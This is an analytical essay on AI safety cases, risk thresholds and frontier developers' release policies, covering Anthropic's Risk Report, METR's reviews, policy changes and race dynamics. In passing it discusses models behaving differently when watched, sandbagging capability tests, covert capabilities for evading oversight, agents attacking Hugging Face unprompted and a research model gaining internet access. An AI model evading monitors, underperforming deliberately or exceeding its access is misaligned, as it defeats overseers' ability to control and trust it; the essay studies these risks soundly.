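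As a result, they argue, a model counts as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm. Testers still check what happens when a bird hits it, but this is one step among many. Comparable decisions for an AI model would include removing dangerous biology from the training data or rejecting a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

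Critics have found gaps in the arguments of safety cases. One published sketch of a safety case gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the case to confirm a decision it has already made.

The complaint about timing seems right, though the comparison with engines has limits. An engineer can often calculate how a thicker blade will behave, but an AI developer who changes the training data has to test the model to find out what changed. Through-life evidence is therefore weaker for AI than for engines. It is still worth having, because a record of the training data does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

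Better practice might not be enough to make safety cases reliable. Critics in other industries say safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

### How strong the case has to be

A regulator can set a numerical limit on risk. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the deployment. Buhl and colleagues use the example of a chance below one in 10 million per year that an event kills at least 1,000 people. For a deployment lasting a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter, although both concern disasters that could kill thousands. Neither group recommends its figure, but the gap suggests that the phrase "safe enough" gives little guidance on its own.

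A numerical estimate is easier to dispute than a general statement. But a developer whose estimate must fall below 0.1% will be tempted to adjust its least certain assumptions until it does, and a reviewer may struggle to prove that any single adjustment is wrong.

The regulator could instead ask for a strong argument and accept a conclusion in words. The argument could then include evidence that nobody can convert into a probability, such as the quality of a company's security. But readers interpret words differently. When the invented company calls its risk "low", it could mean 1%, which would give full release the higher expected value, or 4%, which would favour holding back.

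Probabilities expressed in words are hard to combine. Suppose the conclusion of a safety case is that a model is unlikely to attempt something catastrophic and that the company is somewhat likely to stop any attempt. The chance of an attempt that succeeds is 4% if those phrases mean 10% and 60%, but 0.5% if they mean 2% and 75%.

The third possibility is to require an answer to every serious objection. This standard originated in a 2006 accident, when a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which focus on how a system might fail.

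Clymer and colleagues recommend using both a safety case and a risk case. Independent experts would write the risk case against the model and debate it with the developer over several rounds in front of the decision-makers. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not supplement them, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but a paid critic could still be useful, especially where the developer has a strong commercial interest in the answer.

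If a safety case must answer every serious objection, reviewers have to decide which objections are serious. One serious objection is that the model may behave well only because it recognises the test, and no company can fully answer this at present. A reviewer who applied the standard strictly would therefore block every highly capable model, but a looser reading would let the reviewer dismiss any objection the developer could not answer. The result also depends on the critics, because a case may have no unanswered objections either because it is sound or because the critics had only two weeks and no access to the model.

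These standards are easier to defend when combined. A developer that puts a number on its top claim makes clear what it is asserting, and a hostile review tests whether the argument supports that claim. A verdict in words alone is the hardest of the three to hold a company to.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Safety cases that claim very small probabilities have a more basic problem. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted partly by fears that a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, that is the chance if the argument is sound. Anyone using the figure also has to consider that it might not be. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound,

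P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in a million but has a 1% chance of being unsound, and that the risk would then be 10%:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The overall risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the figure in the argument. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation inside the argument barely changes the total.

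| Change to the example | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 999 |
| The argument gives a risk of one in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance that the argument is unsound falls to 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| The risk if the argument is unsound falls to 1% | 1 in 9,900 |

A developer with money for one more study should therefore usually spend it on checking the argument or on safeguards that would still work if the argument failed.

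An argument can fail because the theory behind it is wrong, the model built on that theory leaves something out, or someone makes a mistake in the calculation. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, who were among the world's best physicists, expected a yield of about six megatons. The actual yield was 15. Their calculations were correct, but they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

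A 1% chance of error does not seem pessimistic for an argument about a new kind of AI model. The 10% is harder to judge. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the 10% is the risk the company would believe in if it had never seen the argument. This risk is tiny for a new kettle, so the same reasoning doesn't rule out new kettles. But people disagree enormously about this risk for a model that can find and exploit flaws in important software, and the safety case cannot settle the disagreement because the risk has to be estimated without it.

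Under this calculation, some numerical risk thresholds cannot be met. If the risk given an unsound argument is 10% a year, a developer could meet Buhl and colleagues' example threshold of one in 10 million only if the argument had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being unsound. Nobody can have that much confidence in a long argument about a new technology. Clymer and colleagues' threshold of 0.1% would require just over 99% confidence, which is demanding but conceivable.

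How much confidence the company needs also depends on its decision rule. With the invented table and the same 10%, full release has the highest expected value if the company is at least 88% sure its argument is sound. Under a 0.1% limit, it would need to be more than 99% sure. A safety case could therefore be strong enough for a company that weighs expected harm but far too weak for a regulator that enforces the limit.

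### When a second argument helps

A company could justify more confidence by making more than one argument. Suppose it has two, each with a 1% chance of being unsound, and either would be enough to show a one-in-a-million risk. If the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01%, and the overall estimated risk falls from one in 999 to about one in 91,000.

But the arguments may share a flaw. Suppose each argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and 0.2 percentage points of that chance come from a single mistaken assumption that would make both unsound.

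| Arguments | Chance that all are unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1 in 999 |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two, with a possible shared flaw | 0.21% | 1 in 4,800 |
| Three, with the same possible shared flaw | 0.20% | 1 in 5,000 |

The second argument still reduces the risk almost fivefold, but the third barely reduces it further. If the company discovers that one of the first two arguments is unsound, the shared assumption means it should raise its estimate of the chance that the other is unsound too from 1% to about 21%. That chance would stay at 1% if the arguments were independent.

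For AI models, the most obvious flaw that safety arguments could share is that the model behaves differently when it is being watched. This would undermine safety tests, reassuring interviews with the model and a clean monitoring record together. It would also partly weaken an argument that the model lacks the ability to cause harm, because a model might deliberately do badly on a capability test. Arguments based on training data or on physical limits to what the model can reach are less vulnerable to this flaw. Adding one such argument would strengthen a company's safety case more than running several further tests of behaviour.

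### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the nearest thing to public safety cases for leading models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

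Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It covers the company's models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that only staff could use. Eight claims support the rating:

| Claim | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
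| 3. Severe, unknown misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5. Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, general misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The analysis covers the important threats | Sufficiently |
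| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered | Low |

Covert capabilities are those a model would need to undermine the company's oversight without being noticed. Much of the case depends on the first claim, because several of the others treat the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that little occurred. If a model could hide what it was doing, its good test results and the lack of serious monitoring alerts would be much weaker evidence. The eight claims are therefore far from independent reasons for confidence. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

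In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

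In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the reviewers accepted an inability argument, while much of Anthropic's case rests on trustworthiness and control. Both sides reach the same verdict for July's models, but an inability argument gets weaker with every improvement in capability. A regulator therefore could not carry METR's agreement over to the next model, but might be able to carry over Anthropic's reasoning.

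Even the inability argument has gaps. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A model that is good at research may well be better at carrying out a catastrophe unnoticed, though the two abilities are not the same.

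In February, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

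This example shows how an independent argument can support a conclusion when the original argument is inadequate, which complicates the use of safety cases in decisions. If the developer has the burden of proof, a case with a true conclusion and an inadequate argument should fail. But the reviewer's own opinion may matter more than the case if the decision-maker wants the best estimate of the risk. A rule that requires "a safety case with independent review" should specify whether the reviewer has to endorse the argument or the conclusion.

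The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, examples Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic. Monitoring evidence may be losing value more generally, as newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

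A reviewer with extensive access may still be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached different conclusions.

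### Safety cases as an aspiration

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not design.

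The guidelines apply to training, which partly addresses the complaint that AI developers start too late. OpenAI's November rules extend to the later stages.

According to a Chinese-language news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the September procedure works as follows. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond, and then senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI is supposed to pause all affected training if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, could invalidate the case.

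The dissent report is a modest version of the risk case. The colleague who writes it knows more about the system than an outsider would and can start sooner, but has the same employer and may share the training team's assumptions. The vetoes have a similar limit, because the leaders all read the same documents. If neither the safety case nor the dissent report mentions a fatal flaw, the leaders are all likely to miss it.

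*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that the safety policies AI companies publish imply more confidence than anyone can reasonably have. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

A policy built on capability thresholds protects the public only if four conditions hold: the company has named the right capabilities, its tests detect them in time, good enough safeguards exist by then, and the company actually uses them. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, there is only about a 66% chance that all four hold.

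Releasing a model is justified only if the company's safety plan is good enough now. A company could reply that its policy is a plan to be revised as it learns, and that following the plan is safer than having none. That is a fair defence of having a policy, but it doesn't justify a release. If a company is 66% confident in its reasoning, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if that reasoning is wrong, the overall risk is about 3.4%, or 34 times a limit of 0.1%. By expected value, the invented company would choose restricted release at a risk of 3.4%, but would hold the model back if the risk were only slightly higher.

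## How AI companies decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for releasing dangerous models, but neither specifies a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The rules describe acceptable risk in words, and senior staff judge whether a model fits the description. Readers can still tell from the wording whether a company sets a fixed limit on risk or weighs risks against benefits. Anthropic switched from the first approach to the second in 2026.

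### Anthropic's old limit

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It applied this promise through capability thresholds. For example, a model needed stricter safeguards if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

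Anthropic said that if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a model, it would withdraw the model from use, delete the weights if it could not protect them from theft, and pause the training of any model at least as capable. It had weighed the benefits of AI when it designed its safeguard standards, but it could not use the benefits of a particular model to justify a missing safeguard.

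Anthropic's policy did not define the acceptable level of risk. Safeguards were good enough if attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and a footnote left the threshold for passing unspecified. The company's first policy had also required a sixfold buffer in capability testing, one of its few numerical requirements. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. That reasoning was honest, but the change left outsiders unable to check whether the company was staying within its own limit.

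### Anthropic's new comparison

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. This process most resembles an expected-value rule, but without numerical values for the benefits or risks.

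The policy keeps a limit as a recommendation to the whole industry. The limit covers four dangerous abilities: helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping to design new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automating research. Any developer whose model has one of these abilities should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. For known weapons, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The policy does not attach a confidence level to "strong" or a number to "significantly".

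Anthropic itself expects to meet this standard for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee this. For automated research, it says only that it expects to lead the industry and cannot promise any level of safety for AI "this advanced". Its assurances are therefore weakest for the most capable models, where a limit would matter most.

Three firmer commitments depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

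| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

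None of these covers a case where several companies are at similar stages of development and at least one is careless. That case seems the most likely, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the decision would then depend on whether the benefits justify the risks.

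### What the comparison allows

An option can be expected to do more good than harm and still be worse than an alternative. In the invented decision, full release has a positive expected gain as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1.67%, but restricted release is better above 1.18%. At 1.5%, the expected gain is 8.5 units for full release and 21.4 for restricted release. A company that asks only whether the benefits of full release justify its risks would still release to everyone. To maximize expected value, it would also have to compare full release with the safer options, which Anthropic's policy does not explicitly require.

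Anthropic also has to decide whether to count the whole risk or only the part it adds. Suppose competitors' models already create a 3% chance of catastrophe, and the hypothetical company's release would raise it to 3.2%. Full release loses 78.2 units on average if the company counts the whole 3.2%, but gains 74.8 if it counts only the 0.2 percentage points it adds. Expected value should be calculated with the 0.2 points, because holding back would not remove the other 3%.

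A company that counts only the risk it adds beyond its competitors' models has to count benefits the same way. If customers could get 90 of the 100 units of benefit from a competitor's model, the release adds only 10. The extra risk adds 0.002 × 5,000 = 10 units of expected harm, which cancels that benefit even before counting moderate failures. A company that subtracts its competitors' risks but claims the full benefits will approve many releases that add more harm than benefit.

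If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies a decision partly by arguing that its own share is small, its rules require it to compare its safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must both approve.

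This is a useful check on who decides, but it doesn't limit how much risk they can approve. The benefits can also include Anthropic's contribution to safety research and policy, which may be real but is very hard to measure, and the people estimating it work for the company. The extra approval also doesn't deal with the baseline that rises with each release, since every release could pass the same test.

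### The collective-action argument and its critics

Anthropic changed its policy because the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that one developer could pause more easily than several, but said pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

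The old policy already had an exception for this situation. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer had crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. The 2025 promise was therefore less absolute than it sounded. But the exception applied only if a competitor was behaving dangerously or about to, whereas the new policy gives up the unconditional promise in advance.

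Opinions on the change differ. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It adds that the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

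Both seem right. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives little protection. But dropping it early removes whatever restraint it did provide and gives competitors a reason to expect less caution. Anthropic could have kept the limit and used the footnote if needed.

Anthropic's broader defence is that a careful company at the front makes the others more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good safety practices, partly to attract staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. He admits that the strategy works best for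 the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. His argument is stronger on this point, because a company in second place would speed up the field less.

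### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rules still use a limit on risk. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above "acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". The framework has no number for either. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, so it presumably has figures it could compare with a limit.

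The framework is more specific about uncertainty over what a model can do. OpenAI treats one round of capability tests as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts and tools. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is like requiring the upper end of an estimate to be below the limit, so the result depends on how confident OpenAI must be to rule out a crossing. It leaves this to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

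The framework mostly applies to models OpenAI has released outside the company. It covers internal use only in some cases that involve models evading oversight. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the attack on Hugging Face began during internal hacking tests, in which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. A limit that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

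In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework, which uses capability thresholds, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in September. OpenAI explains that a model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold leads to stronger safeguards, but the model can still be released.

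The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework also had an exception like Anthropic's. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition is valuable because it prevents a company from matching the least careful developer, but a company that is only slightly more careful may still be dangerous.

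The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also combined capability thresholds with a risk limit stated in words rather than as a probability. When a model reached a critical capability level, the company would review a safety case before release to check that the risk had fallen to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind warned that whether it followed the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

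### What the decisions of 2026 reveal

A company's choices can be better evidence of its attitude to risk than its policy, but they are hard to interpret. If the invented company chooses restricted release, it may be maximising expected value and think the chance of catastrophe is 2%. It may instead think the chance is 1% and cap CVaR at 250, or it may be planning for the top of a range from 0.5% to 3%. Because all three lead to the same choice, outsiders cannot separate what the company believes from how much it dislikes extreme losses.

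In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were given access so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

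Ordinary expected value can explain this sequence. Defenders gain from getting a hacking tool before attackers do, and the value of waiting falls as they fix the flaws they find. Restricting the model for two months did not require any special aversion to catastrophe. Anthropic's written policy does not explain the restriction well, because none of its four thresholds is about hacking, and the changelog records no such threshold being dropped since April. The company was more cautious than its published thresholds required, so it could stop being that cautious without breaking a rule.

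Both of OpenAI's pauses came after failures. On August 18, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Astra was also approaching the Critical level at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. By early September, the monitoring was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the model automatically if they had not resolved the alert by then (Fortune, 2026).

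In its second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop when it sees a failure, but weak evidence of what it would do if its analysts put the chance of an unseen catastrophe at 1%. Waiting for warning signs, like releasing a model in stages, gives no protection against a catastrophe that happens at full scale the first time.

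Suppose the invented company spends 20 units on monitoring. By expected value, this is worthwhile if monitoring lowers the chance of a 5,000-unit catastrophe by at least 0.4 percentage points, or the chance of a 50,000-unit catastrophe by at least 0.04 points. Outsiders can infer that the company expects to prevent at least 20 units of harm, but they can't tell whether it is worried about a fairly likely disaster or an extremely bad one. It may also be worried about its reputation.

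Anthropic's decision of November 30 is better evidence about how companies handle unseen risks, because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

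Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading has many possible causes, but it does not suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. The decision also weakens the argument that a company cannot slow down unless its rivals do too, at least for several weeks.

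Amodei also gave an unusually direct measure of how much competition reduces caution. He proposes that companies be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which is about a sixth to a quarter of what it would like all companies to do together. Some of the difference may be because the rule is still an experiment.

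Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are less confident about safety than their companies' rules suggest. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

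Employees' worries matter because employees see evidence that outsiders don't. But a news report that "many" are worried could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people with strong worries may be more willing to talk to a reporter. A company could learn much more by anonymously surveying its staff on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Some staff are debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. The invented table shows no losses from holding a model back, but that assumes nobody uses it. After the Hugging Face incident, a company that keeps a model for its own researchers should list the losses from an internal failure in the column for holding back. Anthropic made the same point when it told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

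Outsiders may soon have better evidence about how companies make these decisions. In November, OpenAI began letting researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators whose access is similar to employees'.

### Why a company may underweight the tail

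The invented table includes everyone's gains and losses, but a company that cares only about its own finances would count only its own. Suppose the company is worth 500 units and keeps 30% of the gains from a successful release, with the rest going to its customers. It pays for moderate failures in full, but in a catastrophe it can lose no more than 500 units, whether the damage is 1,000 units or 5,000.

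At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the company gains 13.2 units on average from full release and 5.3 from restricted release, so it chooses full release. Someone counting everyone's gains and losses would do the same. As the chance of catastrophe rises, the two would choose differently.

| Chance of catastrophe | Best for everyone | Best for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.18% | Full release | Full release |
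| 1.18% to 3.49% | Restricted release | Full release |
| 3.49% to 3.56% | Restricted release | Hold back |
| Above 3.56% | Hold back | Hold back |

Restricted release is never the company's best choice. Its main advantage is that it cuts the damage from a catastrophe from 5,000 units to 1,000, but either loss would ruin the company, so the reduction is worth nothing to it. The company would also make the same decision if the catastrophe cost 5 million units. A limited company therefore ignores the size of losses beyond the point of ruin, much as VaR excludes the size of losses beyond its threshold.

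The two columns match fairly well on when to hold back, but only because of the numbers in the example. If the company were worth 100 units, it would release to everyone whenever the chance of catastrophe was below about 14%.

In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Quartz. Having that much to lose gives the company a strong reason to avoid ordinary scandals and lawsuits. But the valuation is much less than the cost of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which Anthropic's policy uses as a benchmark for new weapons. Liability can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but only up to what the company has.

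A company's incentives do not always favour release. If the invented company kept 30% of the gains but had to pay for every loss in full, it would lose 31.8 units on average from full release and gain 0.3 from restricted release. It would therefore restrict the model, even though full release would be better for society in expected value. This could make a company too cautious about failures small enough for it to pay for. For catastrophes, the limit on what a company can lose gives it a strong incentive to release.

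A catastrophe would also affect executives personally, and many of them say they joined the field to prevent one. The calculation describes financial pressure, not what every company will do. But the pressure is constant, and it affects the risk estimates as well as the decision to deploy.

### A race with a shared hazard

Competition adds another pressure, which a simple model with assumed inputs can illustrate. Two companies compete for a prize of 100 units, which goes to whichever releases first. Each can rush or take care. If only one rushes, it wins the prize, and if both make the same choice, they split it. Each rushed release adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while a careful release adds none. In a catastrophe, each company would lose 500 units, whoever caused it.

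The table gives one company's average gain.

| | Competitor takes care | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 50 | −10 |
| Company rushes | 90 | 30 |

Whatever its competitor does, the company does better by rushing, and the competitor is in the same position. Both therefore rush and gain 30 each, although they would each have gained 50 if both had taken care. If a catastrophe also does 5,000 units of harm to the rest of the world, the 4% chance of one adds 200 units of expected harm, twice the value of the whole prize. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risk. Each would rush as long as its own release added less than 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

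More competitors make the outcome worse. With five companies, each gains 20 if all take care. If all five rush, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and each company loses 30 on average, so all five would be better off if none had entered the race. Yet a company that alone switched to taking care would lose 40, because it would give up its share of the prize and still face the other four companies' risks.

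The result depends heavily on how much a company gains by being first. With two companies, if the second to arrive gets 40 units of the prize instead of nothing, rushing and taking care are equally good, and if it gets more than 40, taking care is better. Anthropic's delay may provide some evidence of how many customers a company loses by being six weeks late, especially if a competitor releases a stronger model in the meantime.

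The model also assumes that careful work removes the whole hazard and that both companies know the odds. In practice, a careful release would still carry some risk. A company that underestimates the hazard will rush more readily, and if several companies estimate it separately, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to move first. The pace may then depend on the most optimistic company, even if the average estimate is accurate.

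The same arithmetic can test the Race to the Top. Suppose a careless competitor adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and a more careful company would add one point by joining the race. Joining lowers the total only if it leads the competitor to cut its risk by more than one point. If the competitor instead hurries and its risk rises to 2.5 points, the total goes from 2 to 3.5 points.

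Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree largely about how competitors respond to Anthropic. Some evidence supports Amodei. By GovAI's count, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. But publishing a framework does not necessarily lower risk, and nobody has measured how much faster OpenAI or Google moved because of competition from Anthropic.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now say they want companies to slow down together. OpenAI favours combining collective action among developers with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. In the model, an agreement alone would be fragile because, if both companies promise to take care, either can raise its gain from 50 to 90 by secretly breaking the promise.

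A penalty can remove that temptation, but it has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is smaller. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of more than 80 units is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 400, most of what the company is worth. Quartz reports that Anthropic has warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

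## What laws and regulators require

A government can inspect AI companies and fine those that take too much risk, which companies cannot easily do to each other. But the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set no maximum probability of catastrophe. They mostly require companies to write safety rules, follow them and report on them. Two American proposals would have the government set that limit.

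| Law or proposal | Who sets the limit | What the limit applies to | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The company, which must justify it | Mainly capabilities | The company or the European Commission |
| SB 53 | The company | Whatever the company chooses | The company |
| Proposed cap on risk | The US government | Probability of an existential catastrophe | The US government |
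| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Congress | Capabilities | The US government |

### Four steps in the European Code

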